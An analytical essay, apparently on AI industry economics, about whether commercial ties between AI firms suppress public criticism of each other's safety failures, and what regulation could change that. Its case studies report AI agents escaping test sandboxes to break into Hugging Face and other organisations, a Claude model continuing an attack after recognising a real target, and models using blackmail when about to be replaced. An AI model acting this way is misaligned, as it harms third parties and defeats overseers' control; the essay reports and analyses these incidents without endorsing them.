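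SpaceX's upcoming sale of shares to the public may explain Musk's change of tone just as well as the lease does. On 1 April the company had filed confidentially for the sale, and analysts told Roytburg that the deal gave it a famous customer just before investors set a price. Investors might pay much more for SpaceX if they saw it as a cloud company, since Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet traded at roughly twice the multiple of expected profits that Boeing and Lockheed Martin did. Axios mentions two other motives. Musk's AI business was reportedly using only 11% of its chips' potential, and both Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were feuding with Sam Altman of OpenAI, which Musk was suing.

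The share sale is hard to separate from the tie because it made the tie more valuable. In the condition for speaking, V for SpaceX included both the rent and whatever Anthropic's name added to the share price. Musk's comments after the sale are therefore more informative. SpaceX's shares were trading by 23 June, and on 30 July Anthropic admitted that Claude had broken into three organisations. According to LongPort's *OpenAI*, a news item on a brokerage app, Musk responded on X with one sentence, saying in effect that such things would happen often as AI became smarter and more autonomous.

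It is unclear whether Musk was answering Anthropic or OpenAI, which had disclosed further intrusions the same week. A mild reply to Anthropic would fit the idea that the lease kept him polite, but the lease cannot explain a mild reply to OpenAI. Musk may also have been mild because SpaceX still had a share price to protect in July.

Musk also claimed, in a reply on X, that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg notes that the press release contained no such term and that it may not be in the contract. SpaceX hardly needed it, because the terms it filed let it end the lease for any reason in 90 days. Anthropic's filing from the autumn shows the lease still running and worth up to $120.5 billion, so SpaceX evidently did not treat the three break-ins as a reason to take its machines back. It may have privately asked Anthropic for changes, but there is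 no public evidence of that.

Anthropic now has more to lose by criticising Grok than it did in July 2025, when one of its researchers called the release of Grok 4 reckless. If replacing the capacity it leases from SpaceX would cost a tenth more, the lease saves Anthropic $125 million a month, or $3 billion over two years. A post that raised the chance of losing the lease by one percentage point would then have an expected cost of $30 million. That risk is realistic because Musk runs SpaceX. The investor Gene Munster gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, and his main doubt was that Musk "can change his mind".

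It is less clear whether Anthropic's staff did become quieter about Grok. Roytburg and Axios quote nobody at Anthropic on Grok's safety, but they were writing about a business deal. A more useful source is a 23 July interview with Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in new models. The presenter brought up an experiment in which models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and others used blackmail or threats when a user was about to replace them. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Graham talked about AI models in general and did not single out Grok.

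The report quotes no criticism of OpenAI either, although OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. If Anthropic's staff are as careful about a rival as they are about a partner, their caution more likely comes from a shared reputation than from commercial ties. But one interview is weak evidence, and a guest on a business programme may prefer not to name competitors.

### Grok's sexualised images

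At the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok would alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. X limited the tool to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

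Apple and Google had more direct power over Grok than any other partner, because their app stores distribute both X and Grok. On 9 January three US senators asked them to remove both apps until X fixed the problem, but neither company did. Later that month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, listed dozens of lesser-known apps in the two stores that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them and Google suspended several.

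Money is an unconvincing explanation for this difference in treatment, which looks like leniency towards a big partner. The commission Apple and Google earn on subscriptions sold through their stores is tiny in this case compared with their revenue, and X depends on the stores far more than the two companies depend on it.

Apple had a legal reason to be careful. X and xAI were already suing it for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in its app store, and removing Grok would have given them another example to cite. Google sells a competing chatbot, so it could have faced the same accusation. Removing Grok also carried a political risk, since the Pentagon announced on 12 January that it would adopt it. Removing X would also have affected the many people who use it without asking Grok for pictures. Apple or Google may have threatened X in private, but outsiders could not have distinguished that from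 doing nothing.

Cloud companies had less power in this case. Microsoft and Oracle sold Grok's language models to business customers, but the images came from a tool inside X and the Grok app. Dropping the language models would have been a protest, but it would not have stopped the images. On 6 January xAI announced a $20 billion funding round whose investors included Nvidia and Cisco. The investors had probably agreed to invest before the scandal began, so the round is weak evidence of what they thought about it.

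Rival developers might have won customers by condemning Grok, but some had a similar problem. *Wired* had reported in December that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. Anthropic was in a better position to criticise because Claude did not generate images and it was not yet SpaceX's tenant.

The best-known complaints came from politicians, campaigners and women in the pictures, who had no reason to collect developers' remarks, so these complaints are not evidence that Anthropic or any other rival kept quiet. A researcher could search Anthropic's newsroom and its employees' posts for January 2026, then do the same after Grok's next serious failure. Comparing the two would be a small but direct test of whether the lease changed what Anthropic was willing to say.

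### The breach at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case is the best documented of the three because the victim, the company responsible and an outside investigator all published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was involved.

OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July and estimates that about 700 agents took part. Rivals therefore had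 nobody to criticise for the first ten days after the attack began.

Several large companies had ties to both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Newsio reported that Google, Amazon, Nvidia and five others invested in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023. Amazon and Nvidia had also backed OpenAI, though their interests in the two companies were far from equal. Amazon had announced $50 billion for OpenAI, more than 200 times the size of Hugging Face's entire round, of which Amazon had provided only part.

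| Company | Connection to OpenAI | Invested in Hugging Face in 2023? | Reported response in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Shareholder and chip supplier | Yes | Led an alliance to develop open security tools |
| Amazon | Announced a $50bn investment | Yes | Signed a letter defending open models |
| Microsoft | Shareholder and cloud supplier | Not listed | Signed the letter and joined the alliance |
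| Google | Competitor | Yes | Signed the letter after its publication |
| Anthropic | Competitor with some of the same investors | Not listed | Reviewed its own tests, then commended OpenAI for its disclosure |
| SpaceX | Competitor whose chief executive was suing OpenAI | Not listed | Joined the alliance |
| Thinking Machines | Competitor founded by a former OpenAI executive | Not listed | Its chief scientist asked OpenAI for a transcript |

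The bluntest criticism came from outside the big developers. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, as saying the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a similar request in a personal post on X. This was the closest thing to pressure from a rival in these reports, though Schulman asked questions without accusing OpenAI of anything.

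Neither Stokel-Walker nor Forlini quotes anyone from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia criticising how OpenAI had contained its agents. Such criticism may have appeared elsewhere, but these reporters were looking for reactions and would probably have used it.

The large companies did speak up quickly on a related subject. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, many of them signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance the following Monday. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*.

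Nvidia based its case for open models on Hugging Face's experience. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. That complaint is fair, but it concerns closed models in general and leaves out how OpenAI lost control of its agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models because its chips run them.

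The companies organised within days when a possible law threatened many of them, which suggests that lack of time was not why they stayed quiet about OpenAI's mistakes. Fear of regulation is part of the spillover from one firm's failure to others, so a shared reputation explains this pattern well. A stake in OpenAI could also explain why Nvidia and Microsoft focused on the possible law rather than OpenAI's mistakes, but it can't explain why Google did, because Google had no known stake in OpenAI and competed with it directly.

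### Whether rivals had the same problem

Anthropic had about two days to criticise OpenAI before it learned of similar failures of its own. It began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

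The company's decision to review so many tests suggests that it suspected a similar problem from the start. Such a company has good reason not to criticize a rival, because the same criticism would apply to it if its review found a problem. This is true even if it has no ties to the rival and does not care about the industry's reputation.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed several differences between the two companies' incidents. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used an internet connection that staff had left open by mistake. Anthropic therefore considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It added that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

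The list is selective. Earlier in the same post, Anthropic disclosed that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. But Anthropic let readers check the comparison by publishing those facts. This was more informative than most of the two companies' criticisms of each other earlier in the year.

Other developers probably had similar failures to worry about. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade Research, suspected that top companies had more incidents that they had missed or not disclosed. Mutual restraint should be easiest between firms that expect to fail about equally often,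 and AI developers seem to have been close to that position in July 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both as trying to reassure governments about safety while persuading investors that they would keep growing. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that when Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the White House was days from a deadline for a voluntary framework on advanced AI that it was drafting with the developers. A public fight over whose agents were more dangerous could have led to stricter rules for both companies.

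### The victim and the investigator

Hugging Face had the most reason to be angry, but it also wanted help from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave a friendly quote for OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) said it had given Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. Four days later, Delangue publicly called for "radical transparency", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build defences against such attacks.

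That is more than two-fifths of what Hugging Face raised in its 2023 round, so the company had a lot to lose if OpenAI took offence. Delangue still publicly pressed OpenAI for complete records of what its models had done. Hugging Face was asking for computing instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), and the hope of a deal may have affected that choice.

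Delangue's public comments also served Hugging Face's business. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the company benefits when open models become popular, and that Delangue shared posts praising the Chinese model's "heroic stand". In fact, the model only analysed records of an attack that had already succeeded.

METR had no stake in OpenAI but depended on its cooperation. METR's small team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It wrote that this concern had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

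This admission is unusually candid, and it is better evidence of self-restraint than anything a company said in the three cases. It also shows that restraint does not require an investment or a large contract, since an organisation that needs access to a company's models and records has a similar reason to be tactful. METR still published a detailed, unflattering account, so its tact evidently had limits.

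OpenAI gave access to a researcher who had publicly criticized it. In July, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, posted a long list of questions for OpenAI. OpenAI then let him join METR's team and read its agents' transcripts. This shows that a public critic can keep private influence, although Greenblatt worked for a research group, and OpenAI might have treated a competitor's employee differently.

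### A study that could settle the matter

Several things changed at once in each of these cases, so a case study cannot isolate the effect of a commercial tie. A better study would track many pairs of companies month by month. It would count Google's criticism of Anthropic separately from Anthropic's criticism of Google, because the tie may affect them differently. Counted this way, twelve companies make 132 pairs, and three years of data would give 4,752 monthly observations.

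Most of those months would contain no safety failure that a firm could criticise, so the researcher should first list every serious failure, using regulators, company disclosures and independent testers as sources. A list based on rivals' complaints would miss the failures that every rival ignored. For each failure and each possible critic, the researcher would then record whether the critic commented, how soon, and whether it gave evidence that others could check.

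The study also needs a fixed definition of silence. For example, a company might count as silent only if a search of its newsroom, official accounts, public testimony, and its executives' posts and interviews found nothing within 60 days of the failure. The search should include archived pages, because people delete posts. Two readers should grade each statement with the companies' names hidden, so they cannot guess whether the companies were partners. An AI model could grade many more statements, but the leading models belong to companies in the study, so human readers should check a sample of its work.

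A simple version of the analysis would be

criticism(i, j, t) = a(i, j) + b(i, t) + d(j, t) + β × tie(i, j, t) + error

Here, criticism(i, j, t) is the share of company j's failures in month t that company i criticises, and tie(i, j, t) is 1 if the two have a deal and 0 otherwise. The term a(i, j) accounts for i's usual attitude to j, b(i, t) for how outspoken i is that month, and d(j, t) for how much criticism j is getting from everyone that month. β is the difference a deal makes after accounting for these. The method is a larger version of the difference-in-differences comparison in the Volkswagen study, with pairs that made no deal as the comparison group.

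The researcher should estimate β separately for company statements and staff posts. If ties matter, official criticism should fall more after a deal than criticism from staff researchers, who may know little about the contract. But the line between company and staff statements is not always clear. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI developers signed a letter about slowing the development of advanced AI, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Astral Codex Ten put the chance that the two companies were secretly behind the letter at about 30%.

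### Deals between companies that already like each other

The estimate would be biased if companies make deals because their relations have already improved. Musk met Anthropic's senior staff the week before the lease and was impressed. If his dislike of Altman had already made Anthropic more appealing to him, he would have become friendlier even without the lease, but a before-and-after comparison would count the whole change as an effect of the lease.

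An invented example shows how large the error could be. A company criticises 40% of a rival's failures for 18 months and 20% for the next six. After the two sign a deal, the share falls to 15%. Similar pairs without a deal stay at 40% throughout. If failures occur at a steady rate, the average before the deal is 35%, so the simple comparison gives a fall of 20 percentage points.

If relations had warmed for some other reason and would have stayed warm, the deal caused only the last 5 points of the drop. But if the company became quieter during those six months because it was negotiating the deal, the prospect of a tie caused the entire 25-point drop, from 40% to 15%. The effect of the tie could therefore be 5, 20 or 25 points, depending on why the criticism began to fall.

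Stock market filings and court records sometimes show when negotiations began, so the researcher could check whether criticism fell before or after that date. The researcher could also look at deals that collapsed for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of electricity. If criticism returned after the collapse, the hope of a deal had probably suppressed it, but if it stayed low, the two companies may have got on better.

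The best evidence would come from ties that a company did not choose. Google first invested in SpaceX in 2015, years before xAI existed, and became a part-owner of Grok's developer when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Better relations between Google and xAI cannot explain that tie, so if Google's criticism of Grok fell from February onwards, compared with its criticism of other rivals, that would be fairly good evidence that the stake mattered. The period for this comparison is short, however, because Google chose a second tie later that year when it agreed to rent computing from SpaceX.

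Researchers should also measure the size of a tie carefully. The day after SpaceX and Anthropic announced their lease, an analyst estimated that it would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. SpaceX's filing two weeks later showed about $15 billion. A study based on early press reports would have put the tie at about a quarter of its real size.

A study of this kind would probably take years. Suppose 30 serious failures occur each year and six companies could comment on each one, including two partners of the company that failed. Partners would then have 60 opportunities a year to comment. At that rate, collecting the 170 needed to detect a fall from 50% to 35% would take almost three years.

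## Remedies that change the ties

A government that wanted AI firms to speak more freely about each other's failures could try to reduce what they stand to lose by speaking. In the condition for speaking, g > pV + aL + c, remedies aimed at commercial ties can lower the chance of retaliation (p), the value of the tie (V) or the critic's stake (a), but they don't change the spillover cost (c).

The table applies five remedies to two of the invented firms from earlier. One buys computing from a rival and would lose $8 million by speaking out. The other owns 14% of a rival and would lose $40 million.

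| Remedy | Term it changes | Result of speaking, before | Result after | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on supplying or owning a rival | V and a | −$8m or −$40m | +$30m | Proposals only |
| 5% cap on stakes in rivals | a | −$40m | +$5m | No general cap |
| Taking away the investor's votes | None | −$40m | −$40m | Already the case for Google and Amazon at Anthropic |
| Ability to replace a supplier within a year | V | −$8m | +$28m | EU switching rules, with gaps |
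| Ban that halves the chance of retaliation | p | −$8m | +$11m | No rule for AI suppliers |

### Separating suppliers from developers

The most drastic remedy, structural separation, would stop a company from supplying AI developers while competing with them. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) traces the remedy's use in American railways, banking, television and telephones, where lawmakers often feared that a company controlling something its rivals needed would favour its own business. Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, was writing about companies such as Amazon and Google, and about unfair treatment of competitors rather than silence about their safety failures.

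Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to cloud computing. They would treat computing capacity as a utility, like electricity, and bar the companies that sell it from the business of models and applications. Google would then have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. Anthropic could criticise Gemini without offending the company that supplies its chips, so V would fall to almost zero for that pair of rivals.

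AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other remedies of this kind, including a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. Under the ban, a scandal at an AI developer would no longer reduce the value of Nvidia's investments, but Nvidia would still lose sales if the scandal hurt one of its largest customers.

Separation can be full, with different owners, or functional, with one owner running the two businesses as separate affiliates. Khan doubts that functional separation is enough, because regulators find it hard to check whether affiliates are secretly sharing information. Functional separation would do even less to encourage public criticism, since the same shareholders would bear the losses of both businesses.

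The wording of a ban would also matter. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman describe it as covering goods from any company in which a railway had a stake, but Khan recounts that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1909. Justice John Harlan dissented, warning that railways would find some device to defeat the law. A ban on cloud companies owning AI developers could fail in the same way if it overlooked minority stakes, convertible notes and rights to a share of revenue.

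Congress could impose separation by statute, the FTC could attempt it by rule, or a court could order it after an antitrust case. Khan expects the court route to be the slowest, because the government would first have to prove harm to competition. In *Structural Separation and Self-Preferencing*, Picker also sees limits to what antitrust law can do and suggests that lawmakers will need other tools. But Congress did not pass the bills that followed a 2020 House inquiry into digital markets, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a blueprint for US legislation.

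The blueprint's rules would not apply to a company that uses its data centres only for itself. Google could comply with such a law by keeping all its chips for Gemini. Anthropic would then be free to criticise Google but would have lost one of its main suppliers.

Critics of these proposals doubt that there is a problem to solve. Barnett (2026) uses the label "precrime antitrust" for action against companies that might one day abuse their position in AI. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, reports signs that intense competition could last and favors targeted action at a few chokepoints. Both arguments are good reasons for caution about breaking up companies to lower prices. They are less relevant to silence about safety failures, because firms can compete hard for customers while keeping quiet about each other's accidents.

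A milder rule would let Google keep both businesses but require it to serve all developers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best, partly because regulators might have to rely on complaints from businesses that are afraid to report a company they depend on. A firm that is afraid to criticise its supplier in public may also be afraid to complain to a regulator. Complaints can also be slow, even for large companies. Khan cites one by Bloomberg against the cable company Comcast, which had promised to treat independent news channels fairly. The regulator took more than two years to decide it.

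An equal-access rule could also weaken the pressure that cloud hosts put on AI developers over safety. Microsoft withheld Grok 4 from most of its cloud customers after the model did badly in safety tests, and a strict duty to carry every model might have forbidden that. The rule would need an exception for documented safety reasons, and the host would have to hold its own models to the same standard.

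### Limits on stakes and shared directors

Regulators have already considered whether the largest partnerships count as mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, meaning it can sway the other's commercial policy without controlling it. The CMA decided that none of these three partnerships qualified for investigation.

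| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to control |

The CMA said its Microsoft decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Since January 2025 it has also had a new test based mainly on the size of the larger company, so small UK sales would be less likely to keep a deal like Amazon's from being reviewed. The CMA would still have to find at least material influence.

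American regulators got no advance notice of the deals. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that Microsoft's investment did not amount to control and that OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which require no notice until they turn into shares. As FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter pointed out in 2024, a deal that requires no notice can still be illegal. But the agencies have to find such deals themselves.

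These tests are about influence or control, which an investor can give up while still bearing its full share of the developer's losses. Non-voting shares therefore remove the investor's power to silence the developer but don't change the stake cost.

Only a smaller stake lowers *a*. At Anthropic's public offering price, an investor required to cut its stake from 14% to 5% would have to sell $135 billion of shares. A forced sale that large would probably lower the share price for every other shareholder. A cap on new investments would avoid this but leave the biggest existing stakes in place.

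Shared directors are easier to deal with because Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 already bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing American companies if both are large enough and their competing sales are more than minor. The government does not have to prove that the arrangement did harm. During an FTC inquiry in 2009, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board, and Arthur Levinson, who sat on both boards, left Google's.

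Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board was a less clear case, because Section 8 names directors and officers, and whether it covers observers is open to argument. Microsoft gained the non-voting seat after the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, and said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary.

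Microsoft's departure removed a possible conflict of loyalty but left its investment and cloud contract unchanged, so it still had at least as much to lose by criticising OpenAI. Microsoft also lost a place where it might have heard about a safety problem early and objected in private.

### Making it easier to leave

A developer that can replace its supplier quickly has less reason to fear it. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) reports that three companies hold nearly three-quarters of the world's cloud market, and that fees for moving data out and restrictive proprietary software make it hard to switch. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) suggests common technical standards and a public cloud service. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a shared interface would let a developer move work between clouds without rewriting as much of its software.

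The EU has gone furthest with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act generally gives cloud customers the right to leave on two months' notice, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. It does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a developer with a long commitment might be able to move its data for free but still owe billions.

Standards alone cannot protect a critic that fears losing its supply, because they do not create spare chips. In the table, easier switching turns a loss of $8 million into a gain of $28 million only because another supplier is ready within a year. If every data centre is full, V hardly changes. A public cloud would add a supplier with no model of its own to defend, but Narechania and Sitaraman expect it to increase competition only marginally. Developers can also spread their work across several suppliers without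 waiting for a new law, as Anthropic has done.

Lawmakers could instead try to lower p by forbidding suppliers to punish critics. Some evidence suggests that technology companies use one tie to retaliate over another. Khan cites a 2017 dispute in which Google blocked YouTube on some Amazon devices after Amazon refused to stock competing Google products. That dispute was about sales, and no similar case over a safety warning has become public in AI.

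AI developers have cut off rivals' access to their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf, a coding start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy it. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic seems to have acted to protect its business in both cases. But a supplier that wanted to punish a critic could also say it was protecting its business, and refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal under US law.

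Two existing laws could serve as models. Since 2002, American law has required rules that stop investment banks from retaliating against their analysts for unfavourable reports. A 2019 EU directive bars large food buyers from punishing suppliers for complaining to the authorities. An AI version might require a supplier that ends a contract or worsens its terms within six months of a customer's safety warning to show that it had another reason.

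Such a rule would work better against an open cancellation than against a late delivery, whose cause is hard to prove. It could change a firm's decision without stopping every reprisal. The invented firm breaks even at a 1.6% chance of retaliation, so cutting the chance from 2% to 1% would be enough. A customer that expected to lose its contract might also abuse the rule by publishing a weak accusation to gain six months of protection.

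### Contracts that forbid criticism

Database companies have used contracts to suppress unfavourable test results. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison in which Oracle's software did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that let customers test its software but forbade them to publish the results without its permission. Several competitors adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses.

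American law only partly limits such terms. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, a maker of security software, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms that punish people for reviewing a product, but it protects only individuals who sign standard-form contracts, so it would not help Anthropic with a contract negotiated between its lawyers and Google's lawyers.

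The standard terms for AI models restrict competition rather than criticism. Brookings quotes Anthropic's ban on using its services "to build a competing product or service", and reports that Google and OpenAI forbid customers from developing competing models. These terms can still hinder safety tests by rivals. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access in August 2025, OpenAI had been using Claude to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's promise to make an exception for safety testing protects rivals less than a right written into the terms would.

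In recent years, Amazon's standard cloud terms have allowed customers to publish performance tests of its services if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let Amazon test their products in return. Google's terms have required the largest cloud companies to get its written consent before publishing such tests. Amazon's approach is a good model for AI contracts because it lets others check the critic's evidence and treats both sides alike.

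Nobody outside the companies knows whether their private contracts contain stricter terms, but OpenAI's agreements with departing staff give some reason to suspect that they might. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. OpenAI then released former staff from these promises, except where the promise was mutual. The agreements had stayed hidden partly because they barred the people who signed from mentioning them.

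A law could void any contract term between AI developers, investors and suppliers that forbids them to make true statements about safety or publish tests done with ordinary access. It could still allow terms that keep trade secrets and instructions for causing harm confidential. This remedy would cost very little and would not restrict investment or supply. It would help only if such terms exist and firms obey them, and a supplier could still punish a critic by other means.

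The FTC could find out by again ordering the companies to hand over their contracts. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) suggests a related inquiry into whether agreements between these companies restrict free speech. Holyoak was worried about products that suppress users' political views, but the same orders could cover what the contracts allow one company to say about another.

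### Disclosing an interest

A rule could require firms that comment on another company's safety to state their financial ties to that company. American stock analysts must already disclose in their reports whether their bank owns 1% or more of a company's shares or has recently earned fees from it. The disclosure can be short. The Brookings article, for example, ends by naming Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors, which readers may want to know when they weigh its advice on regulating those companies.

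Disclosing a commercial tie mainly affects g, the gain from speaking. Readers find criticism of a partner especially believable only if they know about the tie, so a firm that disclosed it might gain more by speaking. Disclosure would also make praise for a partner less persuasive. But a firm that stays silent has no statement in which to disclose the tie.

A public register of ties would help more with silence, because outsiders could see which companies had a reason to keep quiet. Aguirre (2024) made a start in *On Labs and Fabs* by mapping all 300 possible pairs among 25 leading companies. Such a map would be hard to keep current while Alphabet's filings do not name Anthropic. Financial regulators may force more disclosure for other reasons. The BIS fears that AI companies could pledge the same asset to several lenders at once (The Next Web, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets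 as hard*, 2026).

### What the ties are good for

Stakes and long contracts serve ordinary business purposes that the stronger remedies would put at risk. Frost and colleagues point to suppliers' better information about their customers and to firms' need to secure essential inputs. Capacity's *What is circular financing* presents the defenders' argument that developers combine financing with long purchase commitments because advanced chips are so scarce. If regulators broke up these arrangements, developers might pay more for financing and wait longer for computers.

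In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand, citing possible unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

Anthropic had a stronger case then than it would now, because it has since sold shares to the public and so has other ways to raise money. The argument still holds for young developers, which may not find an outside investor willing to pay for enough computing. A limit on stakes could therefore exempt small developers, although suppliers can also punish these firms most easily.

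Separation might also make developers race harder. Suppose Google could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early, $80 million of it taken from Anthropic's profits. Less testing would add $90 million to Google's expected costs from accidents. With no stake in Anthropic, Google would gain $10 million overall, so it would release early. With a 14% stake, it would also lose $11.2 million on its shares, so it would wait. Such stakes could therefore make AI development a little safer by weakening competition, an effect that worries economists in other industries.

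Another effect could outweigh that one. An investor with a large stake in a developer also profits when the developer grows quickly, and may fund that growth. Google has supplied Anthropic with both capital and chips, and without them Anthropic might not have been a competitor.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how far the evidence on these partnerships could support any policy. They voted 5–0 in January 2025 to release the staff study, but Ferguson and Holyoak objected to its fifth section, which discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called this discussion speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff themselves had said that analyzing competitive effects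 was beyond its scope.

The objection is fair, and it applies even more to claims about silence, which the study never examined. It does not undermine the staff's description of the contracts, which both dissenters praised, so they would not necessarily oppose collecting more facts. Ferguson also warned against both stifling a new technology with rules and letting the largest companies control the developers that might challenge them. He became the agency's chair three days after the vote. Weber and Levesque thought that the new administration's emphasis on AI dominance was already shifting the FTC's priorities, which makes separation by FTC rule unlikely for now.

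### When competition law gets in the way

Competition law can keep firms from forming ties that are too close, but it can also discourage them from making each other safer. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay a dangerous model restricts what customers can buy. An agreement by cloud companies to refuse any model that failed a test could look like a boycott. The companies might win in court, but they would first face years of litigation and the risk of paying three times the damage they had caused.

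A good motive is not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition was unsafe.

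*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and tell other developers, which would then pause similar work. They could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a law. Alaga and Schuett named antitrust law as one of the main obstacles, and a contract among competitors is more exposed to it than a pause required by statute.

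Ordinary safety work carries less legal risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared research or technical standards against any harm to competition, and one company can criticise another without any agreement between them. Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for public silence, though it better explains why companies are cautious in private meetings, especially since the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

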